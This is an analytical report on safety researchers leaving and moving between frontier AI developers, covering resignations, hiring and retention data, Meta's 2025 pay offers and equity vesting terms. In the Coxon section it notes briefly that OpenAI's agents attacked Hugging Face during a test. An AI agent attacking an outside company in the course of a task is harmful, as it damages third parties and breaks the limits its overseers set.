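Anthropic has lost safety researchers too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and hoped to study poetry. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

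David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned in October 2026, the same month in which OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson's view that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that new rules won't be enough unless the culture changes. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson worries more about ordinary harms than about human extinction. His case shows that not everyone who leaves these companies in protest expects a catastrophe.

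### Jacob Coxon's two departures

Jacob Coxon wasn't a safety researcher, but he left two frontier developers in four months for safety-related reasons. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he believed it was more open about safety.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Before then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and he had raised his worries with his managers. He also looked for a way to stay. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he switched from pre-training to safety research a week before he resigned, while Mint reports only that he considered a safety role. He decided that even safety work at Anthropic made him "complicit in the race".

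Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race to make it do so. He had also concluded that the safety work at both companies was inadequate given that pressure, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He objected to competition itself, so moving to a third developer would not have resolved his concern.

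He lost all his Anthropic shares because he resigned two months before any of them would have vested. He kept his stake in OpenAI and later promised to donate its value to AI safety organizations.

Before Coxon resigned, he met Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to leave. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier. Like Leike, he still had some influence on where others went, in his case out of the industry. By October, Coxon was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI.

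In November he told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit. In the English version of the interview, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), the work might be in AI safety research, but in the French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), it might be in forecasting. Forecasting fits better with the rest of the interview, in which he said that he would ideally do safety research but didn't think there was enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

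Many who share Coxon's fears have stayed at frontier developers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's concerns and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%, The Free Press Journal reports. Believing that AI is extremely dangerous can lead a researcher to leave a frontier developer or to work on safety inside one. The choice seems to depend more on whether the researcher thinks work on the inside can still change the outcome.

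### How the reason for leaving affects the destination

These cases suggest four main reasons for leaving, though several people had more than one. The cases are also only those that reached the press, which favours senior people and dramatic resignations. The patterns support only reasonable guesses about future moves.

When a company dissolves a safety team, most members stay at first. OpenAI moved about 25 people to other jobs in 2024 and seven in 2026, and the Preparedness changes apparently led to no immediate departures. Some leave later, as Achiam did after about five months in his new role. A rival therefore has some time to recruit from a dissolved team, and the offer most likely to work is a chance to continue the same research, which Anthropic gave Leike.

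Distrust of a company's leaders makes people leave sooner, but they can still move to another developer. Leike distrusted OpenAI's priorities and joined Anthropic, whose leaders had left OpenAI for similar reasons. But distrust of one developer can spread to others. Kokotajlo might also have gone to Anthropic, but he chose to work outside the industry. Coxon at first preferred one company to another but eventually rejected both. Someone who leaves out of distrust is likely to join a rival only if people they already trust work there.

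A better role can attract researchers in either direction, as Scandinaro's move shows. Schulman, by his own account, also moved for the role, and Vallone probably did too. Researchers who move for a role don't need to believe that the new employer is more responsible, so they are the most likely to join a company with a poor reputation for safety. But they also have the most to lose if the company changes the role after they arrive.

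People who object to the whole industry rarely move to another frontier developer, since they would have the same objection there. Joe Benton left Anthropic for the evaluator METR, and Coxon turned to politics and non-profit work. A higher salary is unlikely to bring them back, but a binding agreement between the companies to slow down might, because it would remove the pressure to race that they object to.

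These people went where they trusted the leaders, could continue their research or had been offered more responsibility. Hardly any moved because another company had taken the lead in capabilities. No one whose destination is known went to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If one of those three took the lead, it would probably have to offer good jobs and real authority to attract safety staff, because it has no group like Leike's at Anthropic, where former OpenAI colleagues already work.

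## What hiring data show about moves between developers

Firms that collect online career profiles can measure how often thousands of employees change companies, which news stories about individual departures can't do. However, their figures mostly cover engineers and researchers in general, and a profile often doesn't show whether someone works on safety.

### SignalFire's 2025 figures

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published the most widely repeated numbers. It reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also kept 80% of its employees to the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

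SignalFire's Beacon database tracks more than 650 million people. SignalFire took its retention figures for 2023 and 2024 from LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own employers and dates. It left out xAI because the company was too new. Meta's AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn, so Meta's 64% figure covers all its employees.

To calculate retention, SignalFire took people hired at least two years earlier and measured how many were still there at the end of their second year. A press account, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), instead described the group as "employees hired over the last two years". That group would include someone who joined last month and has hardly had time to leave. At a company that doubles in size every year, most people hired over the last two years have been there for less than one, so counting them would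 make retention look better than it is.

Anthropic's 80% two-year retention rate probably comes from a small group. Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022, and only those who joined by early 2023 could have completed two years when SignalFire published. If the group had 150 people, three more departures would have lowered Anthropic's rate to DeepMind's 78%. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large enough to take more seriously.

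The ratios of 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 describe moves by engineers. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), published three months later, defines engineers by job title: software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers, and similar staff who don't manage others. If the ratios used the same definition, they would include an engineer who built Anthropic's billing system but might exclude a research scientist who studied alignment.

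People can also take months to update their profiles, and a DeepMind researcher waiting out a non-compete clause may still list DeepMind as an employer. SignalFire invests in AI companies and advertises Beacon to founders as a reason to work with it, so it benefits from publishing striking findings, although this gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic.

### Counts, rates and job openings

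SignalFire doesn't explain whether it compared rates (the share of each company's engineers who moved) or counts (the number of people who moved). "8 times likelier" sounds like a comparison of rates, but "11 to 1" sounds like one of counts. SignalFire says some of the DeepMind gap was to be expected because DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team, which suggests that it compared counts without adjusting for size.

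The difference can be large. In an invented example, a large company has 4,000 engineers and a small one has 1,000. In one year, 80 engineers move from the large company to the small one and 10 move the other way. The small company is growing fast and hires 1,000 engineers that year, while the large one hires 500.

| | Large to small | Small to large | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who moved | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
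| Engineers at the company they left | 4,000 | 1,000 | |
| Share who moved | 2% | 1% | 2 to 1 |
| Openings at the company they joined | 1,000 | 500 | |
| Share who moved, per 1,000 openings | 2% | 2% | 1 to 1 |

Eight engineers moved from the large company to the small one for every one who moved the other way, but an engineer at the large company was only twice as likely to switch. The small company's extra openings account for that remaining difference. An 8-to-1 ratio could therefore occur even if engineers found the two companies equally attractive.

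Anthropic may still have had special appeal. Its staff also stayed longer than OpenAI's, which a difference in company size can't explain. But Anthropic was smaller than both rivals and growing quickly, so adjusting for size and growth would probably reduce SignalFire's ratios if they are based on counts.

A company that wants to know how many experienced people it might gain from a rival needs counts, but rates are better for judging how willing a typical researcher is to leave.

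### The newest comparable figures

SignalFire (2026), the firm's next annual report, didn't update the 2025 ratios or retention figures. It instead described staffing at six frontier developers and found that 9.2% of their employees worked in human resources and recruiting, a higher share than at the big technology companies. The 2025 figures are therefore dated, but VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta*, a Vietnamese article from August 2026 or later, still presented the 8-to-1 ratio as current.

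Zeki Data, a British data company, produced newer figures in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki's ratios compare hires from anywhere with departures to anywhere, so they don't measure moves between two particular rivals.

| Developer | Two-year retention, all staff (SignalFire) | Hires per departure, research and engineering (Zeki) | Yearly headcount growth since 2022, research and engineering (Zeki) |
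|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. That ratio later fell to about two, so DeepMind was still growing.

A high number of hires per departure can mean that few people leave or that the company is growing fast. In 2025, OpenAI made 5.7 hires per departure, of which one replaced the person who left and 4.7 added to its headcount. If its headcount grew by 97% that year, departures came to about 21% of the staff it had at the start (97 divided by 4.7). The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 7%. These estimates are rough because the growth figures are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025.

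If people leave at a steady rate, SignalFire's two-year retention figures of 67% for OpenAI and 80% for Anthropic imply annual losses of about 18% and 11%. OpenAI therefore lost people at less than twice Anthropic's rate, compared with about three times on Zeki's figures. Both sources have OpenAI losing people faster, so that finding is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

Hiring figures also differ widely between sources. SignalFire's August 2025 article said engineering teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing two to three times faster than they were losing people. That roughly matches Zeki's figure for Meta but is far below its figure of 22 for Anthropic. SignalFire and Zeki counted different jobs and perhaps different months, but figures this far apart shouldn't carry much weight in planning.

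Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI, according to Zeki data reported by Nolan. Although Meta was nearly as popular as Anthropic, none of the well-known safety researchers who left OpenAI is known to have gone there. Safety researchers may avoid Meta more than their colleagues do, or the ones who joined it may have attracted no attention. Zeki's data are not enough to tell which, because they don't separate safety staff from other researchers. They also exclude managers and executives, so they probably miss the people who lead safety teams.

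### A longer record that stops in 2022

Academic researchers have studied moves between companies more carefully, but over an earlier period. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs. To find AI jobs, they searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, then traced people who left those jobs for another company between 2010 and 2022. They built separate networks of these moves for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, covering 23,596 publicly listed companies.

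The 10% of companies that hired the most took 73% of AI recruits in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Companies that had already hired many AI workers also attracted slightly more than their proportional share of new ones. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones.

But the leading group kept changing. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, a score that is high for a company that recruits from other highly ranked companies. In an average year, about 27% of the American companies in the top tenth for AI fell out of it, compared with under 10% for other kinds of work. Some of this turnover may be chance, since there are fewer AI moves, so a handful of hires can change a company's rank. Still, it suggests that AI workers don't stay tied to a fixed set of employers, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who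 hopes that safety staff could move when a different developer takes the lead.

Companies that rose sharply in the rankings were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that didn't. The new staff may have raised the companies' value, but good prospects could also have attracted both recruits and investors.

The study provides little direct evidence about frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, so the network should contain neither. The study treats DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet, so it can't show who left DeepMind in particular. Most of the rivalry between today's developers also came after 2022.

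Li and colleagues end their analysis at 2022, partly because their records of job moves are less complete after that. SignalFire's retention figures cover 2023 and 2024, and Zeki's run into 2026. Both firms may have better data, but they rely on similar public information. The most recent figures matter most to someone planning a move, but they are probably also the least complete.

### Whether safety research is concentrating outside OpenAI

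Fletcher and Khan of Salford Business School mapped a network of about 60 leading individuals and 40 organizations in frontier AI, working backwards from products such as ChatGPT to the decisions and people behind them. The links include jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the centre, with more moves both to and from it than any other organization.

They found that people who cared most about safety tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while commercially minded people stayed or came back. They conclude that this pattern "systematically concentrates safety research capability outside the largest and most popular lab", meaning OpenAI. They therefore expect safety research at Anthropic or Thinking Machines Lab to have little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

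The evidence fits the best-known cases, including Jan Leike's move. But a network of 60 prominent people leaves out nearly everyone who does the daily work, and classifying those 60 as safety-minded or commercial requires judgement. John Schulman, for example, could belong in either group, because he helped develop the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later succeeded Leike.

A list of departures also can't show how much safety research remains, because a company can hire replacements. By Olson's rough headcount, OpenAI still had more than half of the combined safety staff at four developers. But a few senior researchers may matter more than many junior ones. The claim of concentration is therefore plausible for senior alignment researchers but unproven for safety staff as a whole.

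### What a count of safety researchers would need

A proper count would start with a list of everyone doing safety research at each developer on a certain date, including those who later stayed, because nobody can calculate a rate without them. The list would need one definition of safety research for all companies, based on what people do, because many researchers have the title "member of technical staff" whatever they work on. Author lists on safety papers are an obvious starting point, but they would miss people who don't publish. They might also undercount researchers at DeepMind, which reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers in 2025.

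The count would then have to include each person's moves in both directions between companies, and to non-profits, governments and new ventures. It should also include moves inside a company. When OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, most members stayed at the company, so their employer on LinkedIn wouldn't have changed even if they stopped doing safety research.

Developers could make such a count from their staff records, and perhaps some have. Public figures cover only parts of it. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate covers one company and comes from memory, and Olson counted staff at one point in time without tracking their moves. VietTimes reports that by June 2026 more than 15 former key OpenAI employees held important posts at Anthropic, seven of them from safety, but it gives no source. If this is roughly right, safety staff made up nearly half of those senior movers but only a few percent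 of the developers' workforce.

Counting moves reported in the news isn't a reliable substitute. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* lists 14 publicly reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to late August 2026, and its headline describes people moving to OpenAI and Anthropic. Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51 moves over the same period, with Meta as the main destination. The two articles reached opposite conclusions about which developers were attracting people, apparently because they used different lists of moves.

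Even a perfect count would give unstable ratios, because there are so few safety researchers. If eight of them left OpenAI for Anthropic in a year and one went the other way, the ratio would be 8 to 1, but a second person moving to OpenAI would cut it to 4 to 1.

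## Pay offers in 2025 and their pull on safety researchers

Hiring data show how many people changed companies, but not what their new employers paid to get them. Some of those figures became public in the summer of 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their researchers. Its Llama 4 model had drawn a tepid response. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted for Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new group meant to build AI more capable than the human brain.

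### Whom Meta recruited

Zuckerberg began contacting researchers himself in June 2025, according to 이's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, a Korean account of the bidding. On 12 June Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang then moved to Meta to run the new group.

OpenAI lost people next, with news on 25 June that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up its Zurich office, were going to Meta. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, also went to Meta, and four more departures were reported on 28 June. Meta launched the group on 30 June.

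In July Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led the team of 50 to 60 people building Apple's main AI models. Three of his colleagues followed him and others left Apple for OpenAI, xAI and the AI company Cohere, so hiring Pang weakened the whole team.

Meta also recruited Daniel Gross, who had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Zuckerberg agreed to buy the venture capital firm Gross ran with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, before hiring them both, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Gross left a company founded for safety to lead Meta's AI products.

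Among the people who refused offers, the best known is Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines Lab, who turned down a reported $1.5 billion from Meta, according to Fortune (2025), but joined the company before the end of the year. In September 2026, after he had spent about a year there, the Russian article *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he was leaving for Anthropic. He had apparently wanted to leave for some time but waited until Meta had launched its new models. Nobody has reported his reasons.

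Meta had trouble keeping researchers in general, even though it paid more than any other company. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites data from the firm People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The data don't show how many of the 785 were recent recruits.

In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers was only 0.8 years, which mostly reflects growth rather than quick departures. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, so at least 60% of them were new.

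### What the $100 million offers were

In June 2025, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses and that none of his best people had accepted, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*. Within two weeks, Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, judged that Altman had been at least partly wrong about nobody leaving.

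Whether he was right about the bonuses depends on what the $100 million covered. Reports of the bidding mix three kinds of pay:

- A signing bonus is money for joining.
- Yearly pay combines salary, bonuses and whatever equity vests in that year.
- A multi-year package is the total that someone would earn by staying for the whole period, and it consists largely of shares whose value can change.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was "just being dishonest". *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the large offers were for a very small number of senior leadership jobs, and that they were not sign-on bonuses but "all these different things". Wired reported that $100 million was the total first-year pay in some longer deals. According to Asianet Newsable, Beyer wrote that he and his two Zurich colleagues had received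 no such bonus and called the story "fake news".

However, Fortune reported in August 2025 that multiple sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million. Beyer could speak only for three people, and Bosworth had an interest in calming Meta employees who had not been offered such bonuses. The most likely explanation is that a few people received offers worth about $100 million in the first year, including a payment for joining, and that Altman called the whole sum a bonus.

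| Reported sum | What it covered | Average per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Signing bonus | Paid once | Altman claimed it; Bosworth denied it |
| $100 million | All pay in the first year of a longer deal | $100 million in the first year | Wired reported it without naming a source |
| More than $200 million | Several years, for Pang | Unknown | Reported; Pang joined |
| Up to $300 million | Four years, for top researchers | $75 million | Reported |
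| $1.5 billion | At least six years, for Tulloch | $250 million at most | Reported; Meta disputed it |

A researcher considering a move can weigh a signing bonus directly against the equity they would forfeit. A multi-year package gives them a reason to stay at the new employer, because they would get only part of it if they left after a year.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic replied

OpenAI paid people to stay. Its research chief, Mark Chen, wrote to staff that he felt as if someone had broken into the company's home and stolen something. He reportedly told them that he, Altman and other leaders were talking day and night to people with offers from Meta and were adjusting pay. Bosworth claimed that Altman was making counteroffers to everyone Meta approached. Fortune, however, listed Altman among the chief executives who had said they would not match rivals' offers. These accounts are compatible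 if OpenAI's counteroffers were lower than Meta's.

In August, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, according to The Verge's *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus*. NDTV reported that about 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the full-time workforce. Top researchers would get a few million dollars each and engineers would get hundreds of thousands, in cash, stock or both.

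OpenAI would pay the award quarterly over two years, although Altman called it a one-time award. Someone awarded $4 million in eight equal payments would receive $500,000 a quarter. If they left after a year, they would forfeit $2 million, on top of any unvested shares.

OpenAI has also made some moves cheaper by ending the one-year wait before new employees' equity starts to vest (Walker, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

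*‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei told all Anthropic staff in a Slack message that the company would not compromise its pay principles to answer individual offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level, which sets their pay, and doesn't negotiate the level. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei thought individual negotiation was unfair and that the company expected a bidding contest to damage its culture.

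There is a good case for this policy. A company that matches outside offers pays more to people who seek them than to equally good colleagues who don't, and its staff soon learn to collect offers. A safety researcher who would never approach Meta would then earn less than one who did, which is a strange result for a company that wants people to stay for its mission.

A company that won't match offers will also lose some people it could have kept. Anthropic could take that risk because its employees already had an obvious financial reason to stay. When Amodei explained his refusal, the company was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion.

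### Pay levels in 2026

Ordinary pay at frontier developers is far below the sums in the headlines. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade, according to Fortune China (2026). Focus Online's *Anthropic-Einstiegsgehälter ab 500.000 Dollar* describes an engineering job, improving Claude's coding and mathematics, that pays up to $850,000 a year. Anthropic's applications for American work visas listed base salaries from about $134,000, and two jobs at $1.12 million and $1.38 million.

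Employees get much of their pay in shares. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, calculates that Anthropic spends more than $100,000 a month on each employee, or over $1.2 million a year. That is about three times the top of the advertised range for a staff engineer, so most of the difference is probably stock. Comparing two jobs by base salary alone can therefore be badly misleading.

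Some candidates have spent more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job, which Dylan Scandinaro took in February 2026, at up to $555,000 in base salary plus equity. That is more than Anthropic offered staff engineers, but well below the top of its range for a job improving Claude's coding, even though that job didn't involve running a team. The two companies may divide pay between salary and shares differently, and the advertised salary may not be what Scandinaro received. The comparison suggests that a senior safety job pays about as well as other senior technical work, but it isn't evidence that anyone was bidding tens of millions of dollars for safety leaders.

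### Whether the bidding reached safety researchers

At least some safety researchers received OpenAI's retention awards, since Altman named the safety organization when he announced them. OpenAI evidently thought it might lose these researchers, or thought it would be unfair to leave them out.

It is much less clear that safety researchers received Meta's largest offers. Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai, Bansal, Pang and Tulloch were all known for building models. But the press concentrated on the biggest offers to the best-known people, and companies don't publish the offers they make to individuals. A safety researcher could have doubled their pay by moving to Meta without a journalist noticing, so some may have moved for money even though the famous names were model builders.

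There is also an economic reason to expect less bidding for safety researchers. 宁 argues that companies set these offers by asking how much they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so someone who makes it more efficient can save the company tens of millions. Aaron Sines, an AI recruiter quoted by 이, estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 people worldwide can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. Ben Mann of Anthropic confirmed that Meta's offers were real and said they were cheap compared with the value such people create.

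Safety research seldom saves a company money directly. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people outside the company, so companies tend to pay less for safety research than it is worth to society. The exceptions are skills that also improve products. For example, a company might have bid for John Schulman for his work on ChatGPT alone.

宁 also thinks high pay depends on which bottleneck a company needs to solve, not on the particular person, so it will shift when the bottleneck does. If safety problems regularly delay valuable products, as they delayed OpenAI's next model in August 2026, companies may start to bid for people who can solve them. They would probably want people who can get a model released sooner, not necessarily those who would argue for a delay.

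### How high pay frees people and ties them down

A large offer can free a researcher to move by replacing the equity they would forfeit, which matters more as the old employer's shares gain value. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. The unvested $48.1 billion averages about $9 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed that September. Early employees hold far more than recent recruits, so most people would forfeit less than the average.

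A rival that wanted to hire someone with $9 million of unvested options would have to replace the options or find a candidate willing to give them up. A base salary of $555,000 would take about 16 years to add up to $9 million. To replace the options, the rival would need to offer a large equity grant, and its managers would have to believe that a safety researcher was worth that much.

Retention payments counter outside offers. OpenAI's award gave its safety staff a reason to stay until about August 2027, and each further award would extend that period. The award also made it more expensive for rivals to hire them.

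Safety researchers receive retention awards and shares like their colleagues, but a rival is less likely to offer them enough to make up for what they would lose by leaving. The bidding of 2025 may therefore have made it harder for them to move to whichever developer takes the lead, even though it made a few model builders extremely mobile.

A company that suddenly took the lead could outbid everyone for safety staff. Meta has shown that a rich developer can assemble a group within weeks. But Meta paid the most for people who would help it catch up, and a developer already in front has less commercial reason to pay such prices for people who might slow it down. A funder that wanted safety researchers to move to the leading developer could insure them against lost equity, though at these share prices it could afford to do so for only a few people.

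### Mission against money

Amodei said that most of Anthropic's employees had not accepted Meta's offers, and that many stayed because of the company's mission. Sceptics can reply that employees' shares in Anthropic explain why they stayed.

The rise in the value of Anthropic's shares supports the sceptics. Anthropic granted stock options in June 2025 at an exercise price of $2.38 a share, according to Financial Express. Stock awards made to Amodei that month imply a higher value of about $5.40. The shares were worth $17.66 by the end of the year, and employees and other holders sold some for $25.91 each in April 2026. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

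At that price, 1.2 million shares were worth $100 million. In June 2025, the same shares were worth between $2.9 million and $6.5 million. An employee who held that many would have lost nothing by refusing a $100 million package from Meta.

But nobody knew this in the summer of 2025. Anthropic was a private company whose shares could have fallen, and its employees could sell them only when the company arranged a sale. Vested Meta shares could be sold on any trading day. A risk-averse person who cared only about money would surely have swapped $6.5 million of uncertain stock for $100 million from Meta. If anyone at Anthropic refused an offer on those terms, the more natural explanation is commitment to the mission, or at least unusual confidence in the company.

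It isn't known how many Anthropic employees received offers from Meta. Bosworth said that Meta made its largest offers to very few people. If only ten of those people worked at Anthropic, the fact that most of the company's employees stayed is almost no evidence of how they would have responded to such an offer.

Conviction and financial interest are also hard to separate because they can rest on the same belief. A researcher who expects AI to become enormously powerful has a reason to work on its safety and a reason to expect shares in a leading AI company to rise sharply. That researcher could refuse Meta's offer out of conviction and become rich as a result. Some people may have refused only because they doubted that Meta could build a good model.

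The retention figures slightly support mission over pay as the reason staff stay. SignalFire found that Anthropic kept more of its staff than OpenAI did in 2023 and 2024, before most of this rise in Anthropic's share price. But OpenAI went through a leadership crisis in those years, which could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are non-binding, and each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Other employees have pledged shares too, and Mowshowitz notes that a special class of voting shares is allotted almost entirely in proportion to those pledges. People who give their shares away probably aren't working mainly to get rich, but they might still stay for the money so that they have more to give.

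Better evidence would include, for each person Meta approached, the size and form of the offer, the value of the person's equity that day, and whether the person accepted. If people with little equity refused as often as those with a lot, Anthropic's share price could not be the main reason for refusing. Anthropic and Meta each hold part of this information, and neither has much reason to release it.

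The stock-market listing offers a more practical test. Most shareholders cannot sell freely for up to 180 days, until about May 2027, although employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If money was keeping safety researchers at Anthropic, more should leave once they have sold shares and have little left to vest. But wealth also allows someone devoted to safety to take a badly paid job at a non-profit, so where researchers go will be better evidence than how many leave. Moves to whichever rival pays most would support the sceptics, while Amodei's view would be supported if researchers left for lower-paid safety work.

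Recruits who join Anthropic after the listing will receive shares in a company already worth more than $1 trillion, which can't plausibly grow another 35-fold. If safety researchers still choose Anthropic over a rival that offers them much more, its past share gains won't explain their choice.

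## What a researcher gives up in equity by leaving

Unvested equity is usually the largest sum a safety researcher loses by changing employers. OpenAI (2024) told departing staff in a standard letter that their units would stop vesting on their last day. Under the accompanying agreement, all unvested equity expired. Researchers who leave normally keep their vested equity, but at a private company they may wait years to sell it.

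### From a grant to cash

A developer promises a recruit equity, usually as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option lets the holder buy a share later at an exercise price set on the day of the grant. It is worth only the amount by which the share price exceeds the exercise price. An RSU is a promise of a share at no cost, so it keeps some value even if the share price falls.

The grant then vests, typically over four years. Under the traditional one-year cliff that Walker describes, nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vests at once. The rest vests monthly or quarterly. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options on this schedule when he joined in 2024, with monthly vesting after the first year. Dario Amodei's RSUs from 2025 vest quarterly.

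Shares in a private company are hard to sell even after they vest. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported that Anthropic, six months before it listed, warned that any share sale without its board's approval was void. Staff at private companies depend on tender offers, in which the company arranges the buyers, sets the price and decides who may sell and how much.

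OpenAI held a $6.6 billion tender offer in October 2025 for more than 600 current and former employees. They could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, and no more than $30 million worth each. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that about 75 people reached that limit. Together they sold $2.25 billion in shares, about a third of the total.

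A stock-market listing eventually lets all shareholders sell on a public market, but existing holders must first wait out a lock-up. This typically lasts 90 or 180 days and keeps insiders from rushing to sell, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*.

### OpenAI's profit participation units

Until late 2025, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of any future company profits. OpenAI capped investors' and employees' returns, and anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. The units vested much as shares do. But OpenAI was losing money, so in practice they were worth whatever buyers would pay at the next tender offer. They were also less secure than ordinary shares, because OpenAI could use its exit papers to put even vested units at risk.

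In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock and no cap on returns. Ordinary stock is easier to compare with a rival's offer, and the company can list it on an exchange.

### Current terms at the main developers

Competition for staff has shortened the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the policy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reported that OpenAI wanted recruits to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any equity. For a safety researcher, one such risk is objecting to a launch a few months into the job.

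Anthropic seems to have shortened its cliff too, at least for some people. When Jacob Coxon left after about four months in 2026, his first shares were still two months from vesting, which implies a cliff of about six months.

| Developer | Equity | Cliff | How staff turn vested equity into cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stock, formerly profit participation units | None for new recruits since December 2025 | Tender offers |
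| Anthropic | Options and RSUs | One year for an executive hired in 2024, apparently six months for one 2026 recruit | Stock market since November 2026, with a lock-up |
| xAI | Stock, now through its parent SpaceX | Shortened or ended in summer 2025 | Stock market since June 2026, with a staged lock-up |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet shares | Individual terms not public | Stock market |
| Meta | Meta shares | Individual terms not public | Stock market |

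Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta can usually sell shares soon after they vest, because their parent companies listed long ago. SpaceX let most earlier shareholders sell in stages after it listed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Those terms probably cover xAI staff, but reports of the listing don't discuss xAI staff separately.

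OpenAI's staff have had a tender offer roughly every ten or eleven months. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists sales of $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. In the August 2026 sale, OpenAI bought the shares itself at a company valuation of $852 billion, and former employees could sell too.

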